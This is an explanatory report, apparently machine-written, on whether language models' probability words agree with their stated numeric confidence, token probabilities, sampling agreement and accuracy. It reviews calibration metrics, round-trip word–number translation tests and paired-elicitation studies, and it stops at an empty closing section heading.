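# Do language models' probability words match their numeric confidence?

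## Five measures of a model's confidence, and what it means for them to match

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers often indicate how far to trust them. A user who asks which of two rivers is longer may get the reply "It is likely the Loire". "Likely" is a marker, a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is. It is also a probability word, because it names a degree of probability. Research on how models put uncertainty into language is recent. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) collected 53 publications on it, the earliest from 2022.

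Much of this research compares the probability word in a reply with four other measures of confidence: the percentage the model writes if the user asks for one, the probability it gave the word "Loire" before generating it, whether it answers "the Loire" again on another try, and how often replies of this kind are right. The user normally sees only "likely", so it matters whether that word agrees with the other measures.

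### How researchers obtain the five measures

Anyone who can use the model can collect the marker, because it appears in the text of the reply. Hedges can be rare unless the model is prompted for them. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Experimenters therefore ask for markers. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) told the model to include a single marker in every answer, while *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses an instruction to hedge only when uncertain. A language model can then pick the marker out of each reply. Liu and colleagues put replies with no marker in a separate class, which is sensible because a flat assertion also conveys confidence.

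The stated number is the percentage or score the model writes when asked how confident it is. Measuring it also requires only the text. Most prompts ask for a value from 0 to 100 along with the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of 0 to 10 and divided the score by ten.

The token probability comes from inside the model, which computes a probability for every possible token before it prints one. For multiple-choice questions, this measure is easy to calculate. Zhang and colleagues took the model's raw scores for the option tokens, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used the value for the option the model chose. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. The value also changes with the text before the answer. The main limitation is that this measure requires access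 to the model's internals or a provider that shares these probabilities. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) call methods with such access white-box and methods that see only the output black-box, and they note that many commercial models allow only black-box methods.

Sampling agreement does not require that access. The experimenter asks the model the same question repeatedly and measures the share of new answers that do not contradict the one being judged. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a second language model to detect contradictions. The method requires many calls to the model for each answer.

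The last measure, accuracy, requires an answer key. A single answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy here is measured over a group of answers. Marker accuracy is the share of answers with a given marker that are correct. Liu and colleagues call this "marker confidence", an unfortunate name because it measures how often the model was right, which may have little to do with how sure it was.

Labels in other papers need the same care. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compare stated numbers with what they call the model's conditional probabilities. Many of the models they tested did not expose token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probabilities from ten sampled answers per question. In this report's terms, that estimate is much closer to sampling agreement than to token probability.

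The kind of model also matters. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then usually train it further to follow requests. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model toward responses people prefer. Liu and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models because some base models they tried produced far fewer markers on the same questions. Yet Tian and colleagues found that training on human feedback generally worsened the match between the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, and its accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite several other works with similar findings. The models that produce the most markers may therefore also be the ones whose token probabilities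 match their accuracy least well.

### Consistency, faithfulness and calibration

Whether a model's confidence "matches" can mean several things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Consistency is agreement between two self-reports, such as the marker and the stated number. Because the model writes both as text, comparing them requires no answer key or repeated sampling.

Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence a response conveys and the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues tie this to behaviour: a confident statement is faithful if the model would probably give the same answer again, and a hedged one is faithful if a conflicting answer is likely. *MetaFaith* (2025) turns the idea into a score. It splits a response into assertions and gives each one a decisiveness, which is how probable a reader would think the claim, judging only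 from its wording. It then compares decisiveness with the model's confidence in the assertion:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − model's confidence|

An assertion with decisiveness 0.7 scores 0.95 if the model's confidence in it is 0.75, but only 0.5 if the model's confidence is 0.2.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the facts. In Wang and Zhang's version, a share *q* of all answers with confidence *q* should be correct. For example, 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence should be right.

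None of the three implies another. Consider a model that writes "almost certain" and "95%" beside every answer, while half of its answers change on a second try and half are wrong. Its self-reports are consistent, and they are neither faithful nor calibrated. Or suppose a model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time with full confidence. That is faithful and false; Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes". Calibration without faithfulness is just as easy to construct. A model that is right 60% of the time can write "60%" beside everything and be perfectly calibrated, even though some of its answers never change and others change constantly. And if its words follow those changes while its number stays at 60%, the words are faithful and the two self-reports are inconsistent. (There is one exception. If the word and the number each match the same internal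 measure exactly, on every answer, they must match each other.)

Faithfulness is also hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's "own uncertainty" directly, so researchers use token probability or sampling agreement instead. Zhang and colleagues state that token probabilities are one available signal and should not be treated as the true uncertainty. These two measures can disagree, so a report can be faithful to one but not the other.

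### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 100 questions and marks every answer "likely". Its stated numbers average 85%, its token probabilities 0.95 and its sampling agreement 0.75. Of the 100 answers, 60 are correct. Leaving the word itself aside for the moment, the gaps are:

| Pair | Gap in percentage points | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number (85) and token probability (95) | 10 | faithfulness |
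| Stated number (85) and sampling agreement (75) | 10 | faithfulness |
| Token probability (95) and sampling agreement (75) | 20 | whether the two stand-ins for the model's uncertainty agree |
| Stated number (85) and accuracy (60) | 25 | calibration |
| Token probability (95) and accuracy (60) | 35 | calibration |
| Sampling agreement (75) and accuracy (60) | 15 | calibration |

All three numeric signals are higher than the model's actual accuracy, though sampling agreement is the closest to it. It is harder to judge whether the stated number matches the model's confidence, because that number is 10 points too high if we measure confidence by sampling agreement and 10 points too low if we measure it by token probability.

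These are gaps between averages, and two measures can have the same average while disagreeing on every answer. For example, one measure might give 90 to the first 50 of 100 answers and 60 to the other 50, while a second gives 60 to the first 50 and 90 to the rest. Both average 75, but they differ by 30 points on every answer and rank the two halves in opposite order. Someone who wanted to double-check the less confident half would pick a different half depending on the measure.

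Real data show a milder version of this. Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability within each combination of task, model and prompt. Across these combinations, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. Within a combination, the correlation across individual answers was only 0.135 on average. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

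### Error, separation and order

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Lower is better. Suppose the sampling agreement of 0.75 in the invented example comes from 50 answers at 0.9, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 25 are right. Accuracy is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1:

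ECE = (50/100 × 0.2) + (50/100 × 0.1) = 0.15

This equals the plain gap between 75 and 60 because both groups err in the same direction. When groups err in opposite directions, their errors cancel in the plain gap but not in the ECE. For example, if a model gets 35 of 50 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 25 of 50 right at 0.3, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the plain gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.20.

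A system can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and reports 50% each time. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the ECE calculation above, the 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 875 of them, the wrong answer in 375, and 1,150 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Relabeling the two groups 0.7 and 0.5 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

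Yona and colleagues report that published confidence signals mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. To show how modest that is, they simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

Rank correlation can be computed without knowing the correct answers, since it compares two confidence measures with each other. It measures how closely the order of the answers under one measure matches their order under the other. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse (as in the 90-and-60 example), and 0 means no relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the values themselves rise together along a straight line. Neither detects a constant difference, so a stated number that is always 20 points above the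 sampling agreement correlates with it perfectly.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues reported correlation, distance and ECE, and the results differed by measure. Stated confidence correlated slightly more strongly with token probability in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be due to chance. But its ECE was clearly worse in the instruction-tuned models (0.287 against 0.191). With correlation alone, instruction tuning could have seemed harmless or even helpful.

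### Giving a word a number

You can't subtract 85% from "likely", so most of these calculations require first assigning the marker a number. There are three common sources for that number.

One is a survey of human readers. Tian and colleagues used a social-media survey with 123 respondents to turn phrases such as "almost certain" into probabilities. A survey's average can hide wide disagreement. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took or used "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats a hedged statement as a spread of plausible readings rather than one value. Because surveys are slow, some researchers have a language model score the wording as a whole instead of human readers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model's scores had a correlation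 of 0.884 with human ratings on short texts. The model therefore ordered the texts much as people did, but its scores could still be consistently too high or too low.

Another way to translate a probability word into a number is to ask the model what probability the word stands for. Its answer can differ from the human translation. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, which put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with a human benchmark of about 37%.

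The number can also come from marker accuracy, the share of answers with a given marker that were correct. If 60 of 100 answers marked "likely" were right, "likely" counts as 60%. Liu and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a model may use a marker differently from people but still consistently, in which case readers could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan apply the same reasoning to the model's own uncertainty. They replace the share of correct answers with the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which the marker appears, which they call marker internal confidence.

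Whether a model's words match its numbers can depend on which of these sources is used. In the invented example, suppose surveyed readers put "likely" at 70 and the model itself translates it as 85.

| Source of the number | "Likely" counts as | Gap to stated number (85) | Gap to sampling agreement (75) | Gap to accuracy (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of readers | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Model's own translation | 85 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
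| Record of correct answers | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

When the model itself translates the word into a number, the result matches its stated number exactly, and both are badly overconfident. The word is perfectly calibrated if we instead give it the percentage of answers that were correct when the model used it, but it then differs from the stated number. The zero in the last row doesn't show that the word is calibrated, however, because the 60 was calculated from the same answers it is meant to predict. A fair test has to calculate the percentage on one set of questions and apply it to another.

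Tian and colleagues compared two ways of assigning numbers to likelihood phrases, and the choice changed whether Claude 2, a 2023 model, was better calibrated with phrases or with stated numbers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the model's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.204. When it chose from a list of likelihood phrases instead, the ECE was slightly worse, at 0.238, with the survey's values for the phrases, but only 0.049 with values based on accuracy on held-out questions. The choice of values also changed which did better for Claude 2 on the two other question sets. For GPT-4 it made no such difference on SciQ, where the phrases did better than the stated numbers with either set of values, or on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where they did worse with either set.

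The comparison is also uneven, because the accuracy-based values were set using the correct answers and the raw stated numbers were not. Tian and colleagues also report ECE after temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all the confidences with a single fitted parameter. After scaling, Claude 2's phrases on SciQ have an ECE of 0.026 under the survey's values and 0.056 under the accuracy-based ones, and its stated numbers have an ECE of 0.054. The survey's values had the highest error of the three before scaling and have the lowest after it. On these questions, they seem to have been wrong mostly in their overall level, which a single adjustment could correct.

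## Whether a model translates its own words and numbers consistently

One way to test a model's consistency is to check whether, if it describes 70% as "likely", it also reads "likely" as about 70%. This is simpler than comparing its words with surveys or answer keys, because it uses only the model's own translations and involves no factual questions. Petridis and colleagues ran this check on their 19 models, which range from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

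### From a number to a word and back

Each trial used two separate queries. In the first, the model received a number from 0 (an event will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will) and returned the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In the second, the model received only that word or phrase and had to give the probability it represents.

Suppose a model turns 70 into "likely" and later turns "likely" into 80. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, which is 10 here. If *x* is the number given to the model and *y* is the number that comes back,

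round-trip error = |*x* − *y*|

and a model's score is the average over all its trials. Petridis and colleagues drew 30 whole numbers at random and ran the full trip five times for each, which makes 150 trials per model. They left every model at its default level of randomness because most users can't change it.

A model that ignored its input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, assuming the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A model's translations are therefore closer to the original numbers than a constant answer only if its average error is below 25. Random guessing is a weaker baseline, because two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average. An error of 30 would be better than random guessing but worse than always answering 50.

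Zero is too strict a target, because a model with a small vocabulary can't return every number. Say it returns only *k* different numbers, spaced as well as possible. They divide the scale into *k* equal bins of width 100/*k*, with one number in the middle of each. An input is then at most 50/*k* from the middle of its bin, and every distance up to that limit is equally likely, so the average is half the limit:

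smallest average error = ½ × 50/*k* = 25/*k*

With *k* = 1, this is the model that always answers 50, and the formula gives 25 again.

GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers over its 150 trials. The smallest possible average error with nine values is 25/9 = 2.78, and its actual error was 5.02, which is 2.24 points higher. In their main text, Petridis and colleagues attribute this kind of excess to genuine inconsistency, but their appendix adds that badly spaced values can also cause it. Spacing could explain most of it. A model could return only 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 100, which are natural values for phrases running from "impossible" to "certain", and always pick the phrase with the nearest value. It would be perfectly consistent, but its average error would still be 4.5, because inputs such as 37 and 63 are far from any of its values.

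### Large models and small ones

The errors ranged from 4.49 for GPT-5.5 to 27.71 for Llama3-8B. Twelve of the 19 models had errors below 10, and four had errors above 25: Qwen-14B (26.31), GPT-5.4-nano (26.77), Mistral-7B (27.01) and Llama3-8B.

Within each family of models, the smallest version did much worse than the larger ones:

| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4: 5.02 | mini: 8.98 | nano: 26.77 |
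| Claude 4.5 | Opus: 6.63 | Sonnet: 6.02 | Haiku: 15.02 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 7.05 | – | mini: 12.81 |
| Gemma4 | 26B: 7.61 | – | 8B: 20.69 |

Model size is a plausible cause, but models in one family can also differ in their training. Petridis and colleagues caution that two or three models per family are too few to show that size has an effect.

A high error can come from choosing the word or from turning it back into a number. Gemma4-8B's choice of word was very unstable, averaging close to three different words over five attempts at the same number. GPT-5.4-nano chose its words about as consistently as GPT-5 did, and its errors came mostly from turning the word back into a number. In a separate test, it sometimes read the scale backwards. A model that returned 100 − *x* instead of *x* on half its trials and was perfect on the rest would have an average error of 25. Reversals may explain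 GPT-5.4-nano's average error of 26.77, but the average doesn't show what went wrong on each trial.

The benchmark of 25 is also approximate. It is the average error from always answering 50 when the numbers are spread evenly over the whole scale, and with only 30 draws, that error could easily be 2 or 3 points higher or lower. All four of the worst models are within 3 points of 25, so it is safer to conclude only that they did no better than a constant answer, not that they did worse.

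Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's output numbers were related to its input numbers. They randomly re-paired the inputs and outputs 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. This happened in about 10% of the shuffles for Mistral-7B, so its answers may have been unrelated to the inputs. It almost never happened for Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano, so their answers evidently preserved some information about the input, though they were so scattered that always answering 50 would probably have been more accurate. Llama3-8B was borderline, with a p-value of 0.009 in a set of 19 tests.

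These p-values may be too optimistic. The 30 draws included duplicates, so the 150 trials are repeated measurements of only 26 distinct numbers. A model that returns a good value for 43 will probably do so on most of its attempts. Shuffling those attempts as if they were five independent successes would overstate the evidence, and Petridis and colleagues don't describe keeping the repeats together. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, whose error is far below what chance would produce, but it could change the conclusion about Llama3-8B.

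### Vague words and private dictionaries

Some round-trip error comes from ordinary vagueness. Suppose a person uses "likely" for anything from 60% to 85% and, when asked for a single number, says 75%. A round trip that starts at 62% then ends at 75%, an error of 13 percentage points, even though the person has been consistent. The 25/*k* formula allows for a limited number of values, but not for words that cover wide or overlapping ranges.

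Context also affects what a word means. In the human studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. They also read it as higher when the consequences were more severe, with frequency held constant. The round trip mentions no event, so the model must give one number even though a person could fairly ask what the word describes. Outside an experiment, the model may not give a number at all. *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which four commercial models received patient-style messages containing words such as "rare" and "common". In some conditions, the models declined to give a figure in more than 90% of cases.

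A low error can also be misleading. A model that called 80% "unlikely" and read "unlikely" as 80% would have a perfect score because its translations would be consistent in both directions. Researchers can sometimes use a model's right and wrong answers to work out which probabilities its words correspond to, as Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. A person reading one reply can't do that and will take "unlikely" in its usual sense.

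### Do opposites add up to 100?

If "likely" and "unlikely" are mirror images, their numbers should sum to 100. Petridis and colleagues tested this with a one-way translation. They gave each model eleven expressions, one at a time and ten times each, and asked only for a number. Four pairs of opposites were available among the eleven. For each pair they calculated

gap = average for the word + average for its opposite − 100

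and did the same for a human benchmark, a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies by Mosteller and Youtz.

| Pair | Gap, people | Gap, 19 models | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely and unlikely | −15 | −4.29 | 5.37 |
| probable and improbable | −16 | −8.75 | 6.91 |
| very likely and very unlikely | −7 | −4.26 | 2.89 |
| certain and impossible | −2 | −0.07 | 1.24 |

The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 on average, and people's add up to 85. The models are more symmetrical because they give both words higher numbers than people do, which brings the total closer to 100. But the standard deviation across models is larger than their average gap from 100, so a particular model's total could be well below 100 or above it.

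A coherent speaker might not score zero here. The probability that it rains and the probability that it doesn't must sum to 100%, but the values a speaker gives "likely" and "unlikely" need not. Someone who uses "unlikely" for about 15% and "likely" for about 70% has made no mistake in probability, and can use other words for the values in between. A zero gap also doesn't guarantee correct readings. A model that read "likely" as 20% and "unlikely" as 80% would pass with both words backwards. The round trip would catch that error unless the model also reversed the scale when choosing its words.

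### What happens when the model explains its number

Petridis and colleagues repeated the one-way translation but also asked the models to give a reason in three or four sentences. Most models then answered more consistently, and on "very unlikely", every model whose answers had varied noticeably now varied less. But the models did not move toward a shared set of numbers for the words. Their numbers stayed above the human ones, and a few small open models, including Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, moved further from the human values for "possible" and "probable".

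For some models and words, the request made the results worse, and the written reasons suggest how. In early trials, models sometimes treated a higher number as less likely, so the prompt stated that 0 means no chance and 100 means certainty. GPT-5.4-nano still had trouble with "impossible", a word that should leave no doubt. In some explanations it sensibly gave a number near zero, in others it chose 50% for lack of context, and in at least one it reversed the scale and gave 90%.

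GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, misinterpreted the task in several trials on "certain" and "almost certain". It estimated the probability that anyone would write the text of the prompt, with its nested quotation marks. In one of these trials it gave "almost certain" a value of 1 out of 100, which tells us little about how the model interprets the phrase.

The increase for "possible" may be easier to justify. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave almost constant numbers for nearly every other word, but their numbers for "possible" spread out when they had to explain their answers. People also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining may bring out both senses, but they had only ten answers per model and word and did not test whether those answers form two clusters.

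The prompt specified a structured reply with two fields, "number" and "reason", in that order. A model that follows this order writes its number first, so the visible explanation cannot influence it. Requesting a reason could still affect the number, through the longer instructions or any hidden reasoning before the reply. But the steadier numbers are weak evidence that working through a reason helps, and the reasons may be justifications made up afterwards. The round-trip queries included no request for explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining brings the two directions of translation into closer agreement.

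### When the model has an opinion about the statement

The number a model assigns to a probability word can also depend on whether the model itself rates the statement as true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. They gave the models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks the statement is. The model's own estimate of whether the boss has two pets should not affect its answer.

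The researchers combined 60 statements that nobody could check without knowing the people involved with 14 expressions such as "almost certain" and "doubtful", and collected answers from 94 people. They scored each model's answer by the share of human answers that gave the same number. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people did on average. Most of these models therefore translated the words into numbers much as people do when there was no fact to recognize.

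Belem and colleagues then switched to simple trivia, with 30 true statements and 30 false ones. Agreement with the original human answers fell by 4.3 points on average for the models and by 0.9 for people. The six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers used the same words. The difference reached 49.5 points for "possible". A model could therefore interpret "possible" as a fair chance in one sentence and as almost no chance in another, depending on whether it recognized the statement as true.

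This shift more likely comes from the models mixing their own beliefs with the speaker's than from a sound inference about the speaker. A small shift could be justified, because people are more often right than wrong about simple facts, so a speaker who calls a true statement "likely" may be a little surer of it than one who says the same of a false statement. But human listeners could reason the same way, and their answers shifted far less.

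The effect also appeared in two further checks. On 400 statements from school science questions, every model except the smallest, Gemma 2B, gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements. The gaps ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points. The main experiment used each model's most probable response, so Belem and colleagues also used the full spread of probable responses for three OpenAI models. The gap remained, at 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

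The same tendency appears in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists call a finding "probable" and asked for a headline for each. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. The second headline understates how sure the scientists in the passage were, and a reader can't tell that the model made the change. The reader may still prefer the weaker wording, since the vaccine claim is false.

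These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left out speakers and statements to study the words alone, so a model could pass the round-trip test and still change a word's value when it appears in a statement the model rates as false.

### From data to a word

A model often has to work out a probability before it can put it into words, for instance when it summarizes a scientific result for a general reader. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal tested this on a 2023 version of GPT-4 in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint since published in *npj Complexity*. Each prompt listed 20 observed numbers, such as heights, and described a range. GPT-4 had to choose the phrase that best described the chance that the next observation would fall in that range. Some prompts offered five phrases,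 from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", and others offered three. The researchers varied the scenario, phrases, numbers and ranges to produce 360 prompts.

In one example, 12 of the 20 heights (60%) are below 99, so the correct answer is "maybe", which Tang and colleagues define as 41% to 61%. Only 8 (40%) are below 96, so the correct answer for that range is "unlikely". GPT-4 did not see these definitions. It would be marked wrong for calling the 60% case "likely", which begins just above 61%, though few readers would object to that answer.

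Other scores avoid this problem by comparing GPT-4's answers with each other. One required mirror-image phrases for "below 99" and "above 99", such as "likely" and "unlikely", or "maybe" for both. This is a fairer version of the opposites test because the two probabilities must sum to 100% (leaving aside a height of exactly 99). Another score compared five ranges in order of size and required that a larger range never get a phrase for a lower probability than a smaller one.

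GPT-4 did better than random choice on every score but fell well short of full marks on most. It came close to perfect on the ordering test because it often chose the same phrase for all five ranges and the rules allowed ties, so a model could appear consistent without using the data. When Tang and colleagues required the phrase to change whenever the correct phrase changed, GPT-4's performance dropped steeply.

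They also tried telling GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a phrase. This made it significantly better at choosing the correct phrase in all three scenarios, though the gains were small (0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations). None of the other scores improved significantly. GPT-4 could have failed by miscounting the observations or by choosing the wrong phrase for a correct count. The scores depend only on the final phrase, so they can't distinguish these errors. A newer model that always counted correctly could still choose the wrong phrase.

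## Confidence in words and in numbers about the same answers

A model can translate consistently between probability words and numbers but still use them inconsistently when it answers questions. It might read "likely" as 75% in a translation test, then call an answer "likely" in one conversation and give the same answer 95% in another. To detect this, an experimenter has to ask for both kinds of confidence about the same answers, a design known as paired elicitation. The experiments below also used an answer key because they mainly tested how well each format is calibrated.

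### Choices that affect the comparison

The experimenter can ask for the word and the number in one reply or in separate conversations. If both are in one reply, they describe the same answer. In separate conversations, the model may answer "the Loire" once and "the Rhône" the next time, so the word and the number describe different answers. One solution is to fix the answer in advance and ask about it in two fresh conversations. This changes the task slightly, because the model then rates an answer given in the prompt.

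Asking for confidence at a different time can change a model's calibration, even when the format stays the same. When Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the SciQ science questions, the ECE was 0.234 when it stated a number together with its answer and 0.340 when it did so in a follow-up turn. That difference of 0.106 is larger than the 0.068 difference in ECE between ChatGPT's stated numbers and its likelihood phrases on the same questions. Comparisons between words and numbers therefore need a control, such as the difference between two ways of asking for the number.

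The experimenter must also decide whether the model may use its own wording or must choose from a fixed list. Free wording is closer to ordinary use, but some replies will contain no expression of confidence, and others will contain phrases that no conversion table covers. A fixed list is easy to score, but if it runs in order from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", it is in effect a numeric scale, since a model can choose the ninth of ten phrases much as it would write 85.

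Finally, the experimenter must choose a source for the numeric values of the probability words. Testing whether a model is consistent with itself requires the values that the model assigns to those words.

### How one report can shape the other

A language model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own. Once it has written "almost certain", 95% is much more likely to follow than 60%, whatever number it would have written without the phrase. A number written first affects the choice of phrase in the same way. Because of this effect, called anchoring, agreement within one reply may show only that the model keeps its text coherent. If the word and number differed by 3 points on average in one reply but by 15 in separate conversations, most of the agreement in the single reply would probably come from anchoring.

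Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, allowed only an answer and a whole number in the reply, partly so that a phrase such as "fairly confident" could not influence the number. They did not measure how large that influence would have been. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, noticed a related effect in GPT-3. When they put the same worked examples before every question, the model tended to copy the most recent one.

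Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, often with hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Yoon and colleagues had another model remove these hedges from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then asked R1-Distill for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.042 for the original text and 0.063 when they removed only its explicit reasoning about confidence. Without the hedges, it also rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 95% or 65%, whereas it had used a wider range with the original text. Hedges earlier in a text can evidently change the confidence a model reports later, even when the answer stays much the same.

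### GPT-3 and five arbitrary names

Lin and colleagues trained the largest version of GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 44% of a certain kind of subtraction right, the target for every answer of that kind was 44%. In a second version, five verbal labels replaced the percentages. Each label covered a fifth of the scale and counted as the midpoint of its interval: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

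These labels were the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", not probability words. Lin and colleagues also tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but the names worked very slightly better. GPT-3 had to learn from the training examples which name stood for high confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to express confidence with arbitrary labels, but not how it uses "likely" in its ordinary sense.

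GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction, then tested on multiplication and division and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration error is like ECE, except that its groups all contain the same number of answers. Both errors are given as percentages, and lower is better.

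| Test questions | Squared error, numbers | Squared error, names | Calibration error, numbers | Calibration error, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 22.0 | 29.0 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiplication and division | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

Neither format has a clear advantage in these results. Numbers did better on one set and words did better on the other. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, words had lower errors on both of the other sets.

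Unlike in later comparisons, both versions in this design rated the same stored answers, so a difference between them could not come from a change of answer. Lin and colleagues also compared the errors of the two versions on each type of multiplication and division question and found a high correlation. But two versions can have equal errors and still express different confidence. For example, if the model is right on half the questions of some type, a confidence of 40% and a confidence of 60% have the same expected squared error.

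### Stated numbers and likelihood phrases

Tian and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them and used real likelihood phrases. Separate prompts asked for an answer with a number or an answer with a phrase from a fixed list. They converted the phrases with either the reader survey or each phrase's accuracy, which they calculated on four fifths of the questions and applied to the remaining fifth, in rotation. Besides SciQ and TriviaQA, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The results for three of their models, in ECE, were:

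| Model and questions | Stated number | Phrase, survey values | Phrase, accuracy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.234 | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
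| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | 0.196 | 0.071 | 0.019 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.376 | 0.047 |

With the survey's values, the phrases had a lower ECE than the numbers in seven of the nine rows. For Claude 2, however, the phrases had a higher ECE on all three question sets. The accuracy values gave the largest improvements, especially on TruthfulQA, but they were calculated using the correct answers.

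The wording of the request for a number mattered just as much. When ChatGPT had to give four guesses with a probability for each, instead of a single guess, the ECE of its stated numbers on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065. That is nearly the same as the 0.064 for phrases with accuracy values, and it did not require knowing the correct answers. Someone who tried only the single-guess prompt could have concluded that ChatGPT is much better calibrated in words than in numbers.

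Tian and colleagues also dropped the least confident answers at every cut-off and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. On SciQ, ChatGPT scored 0.744 with numbers. With phrases, it scored 0.703 using the survey's values and 0.674 using the accuracy values. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2 also scored highest with numbers on SciQ, although the differences for GPT-4 were small. The format with the better ECE was therefore often worse for finding doubtful answers. However, this score also rises with overall accuracy, and each prompt produced its own set of answers, so the differences may partly reflect accuracy rather than confidence.

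### Three formats for reasoning models

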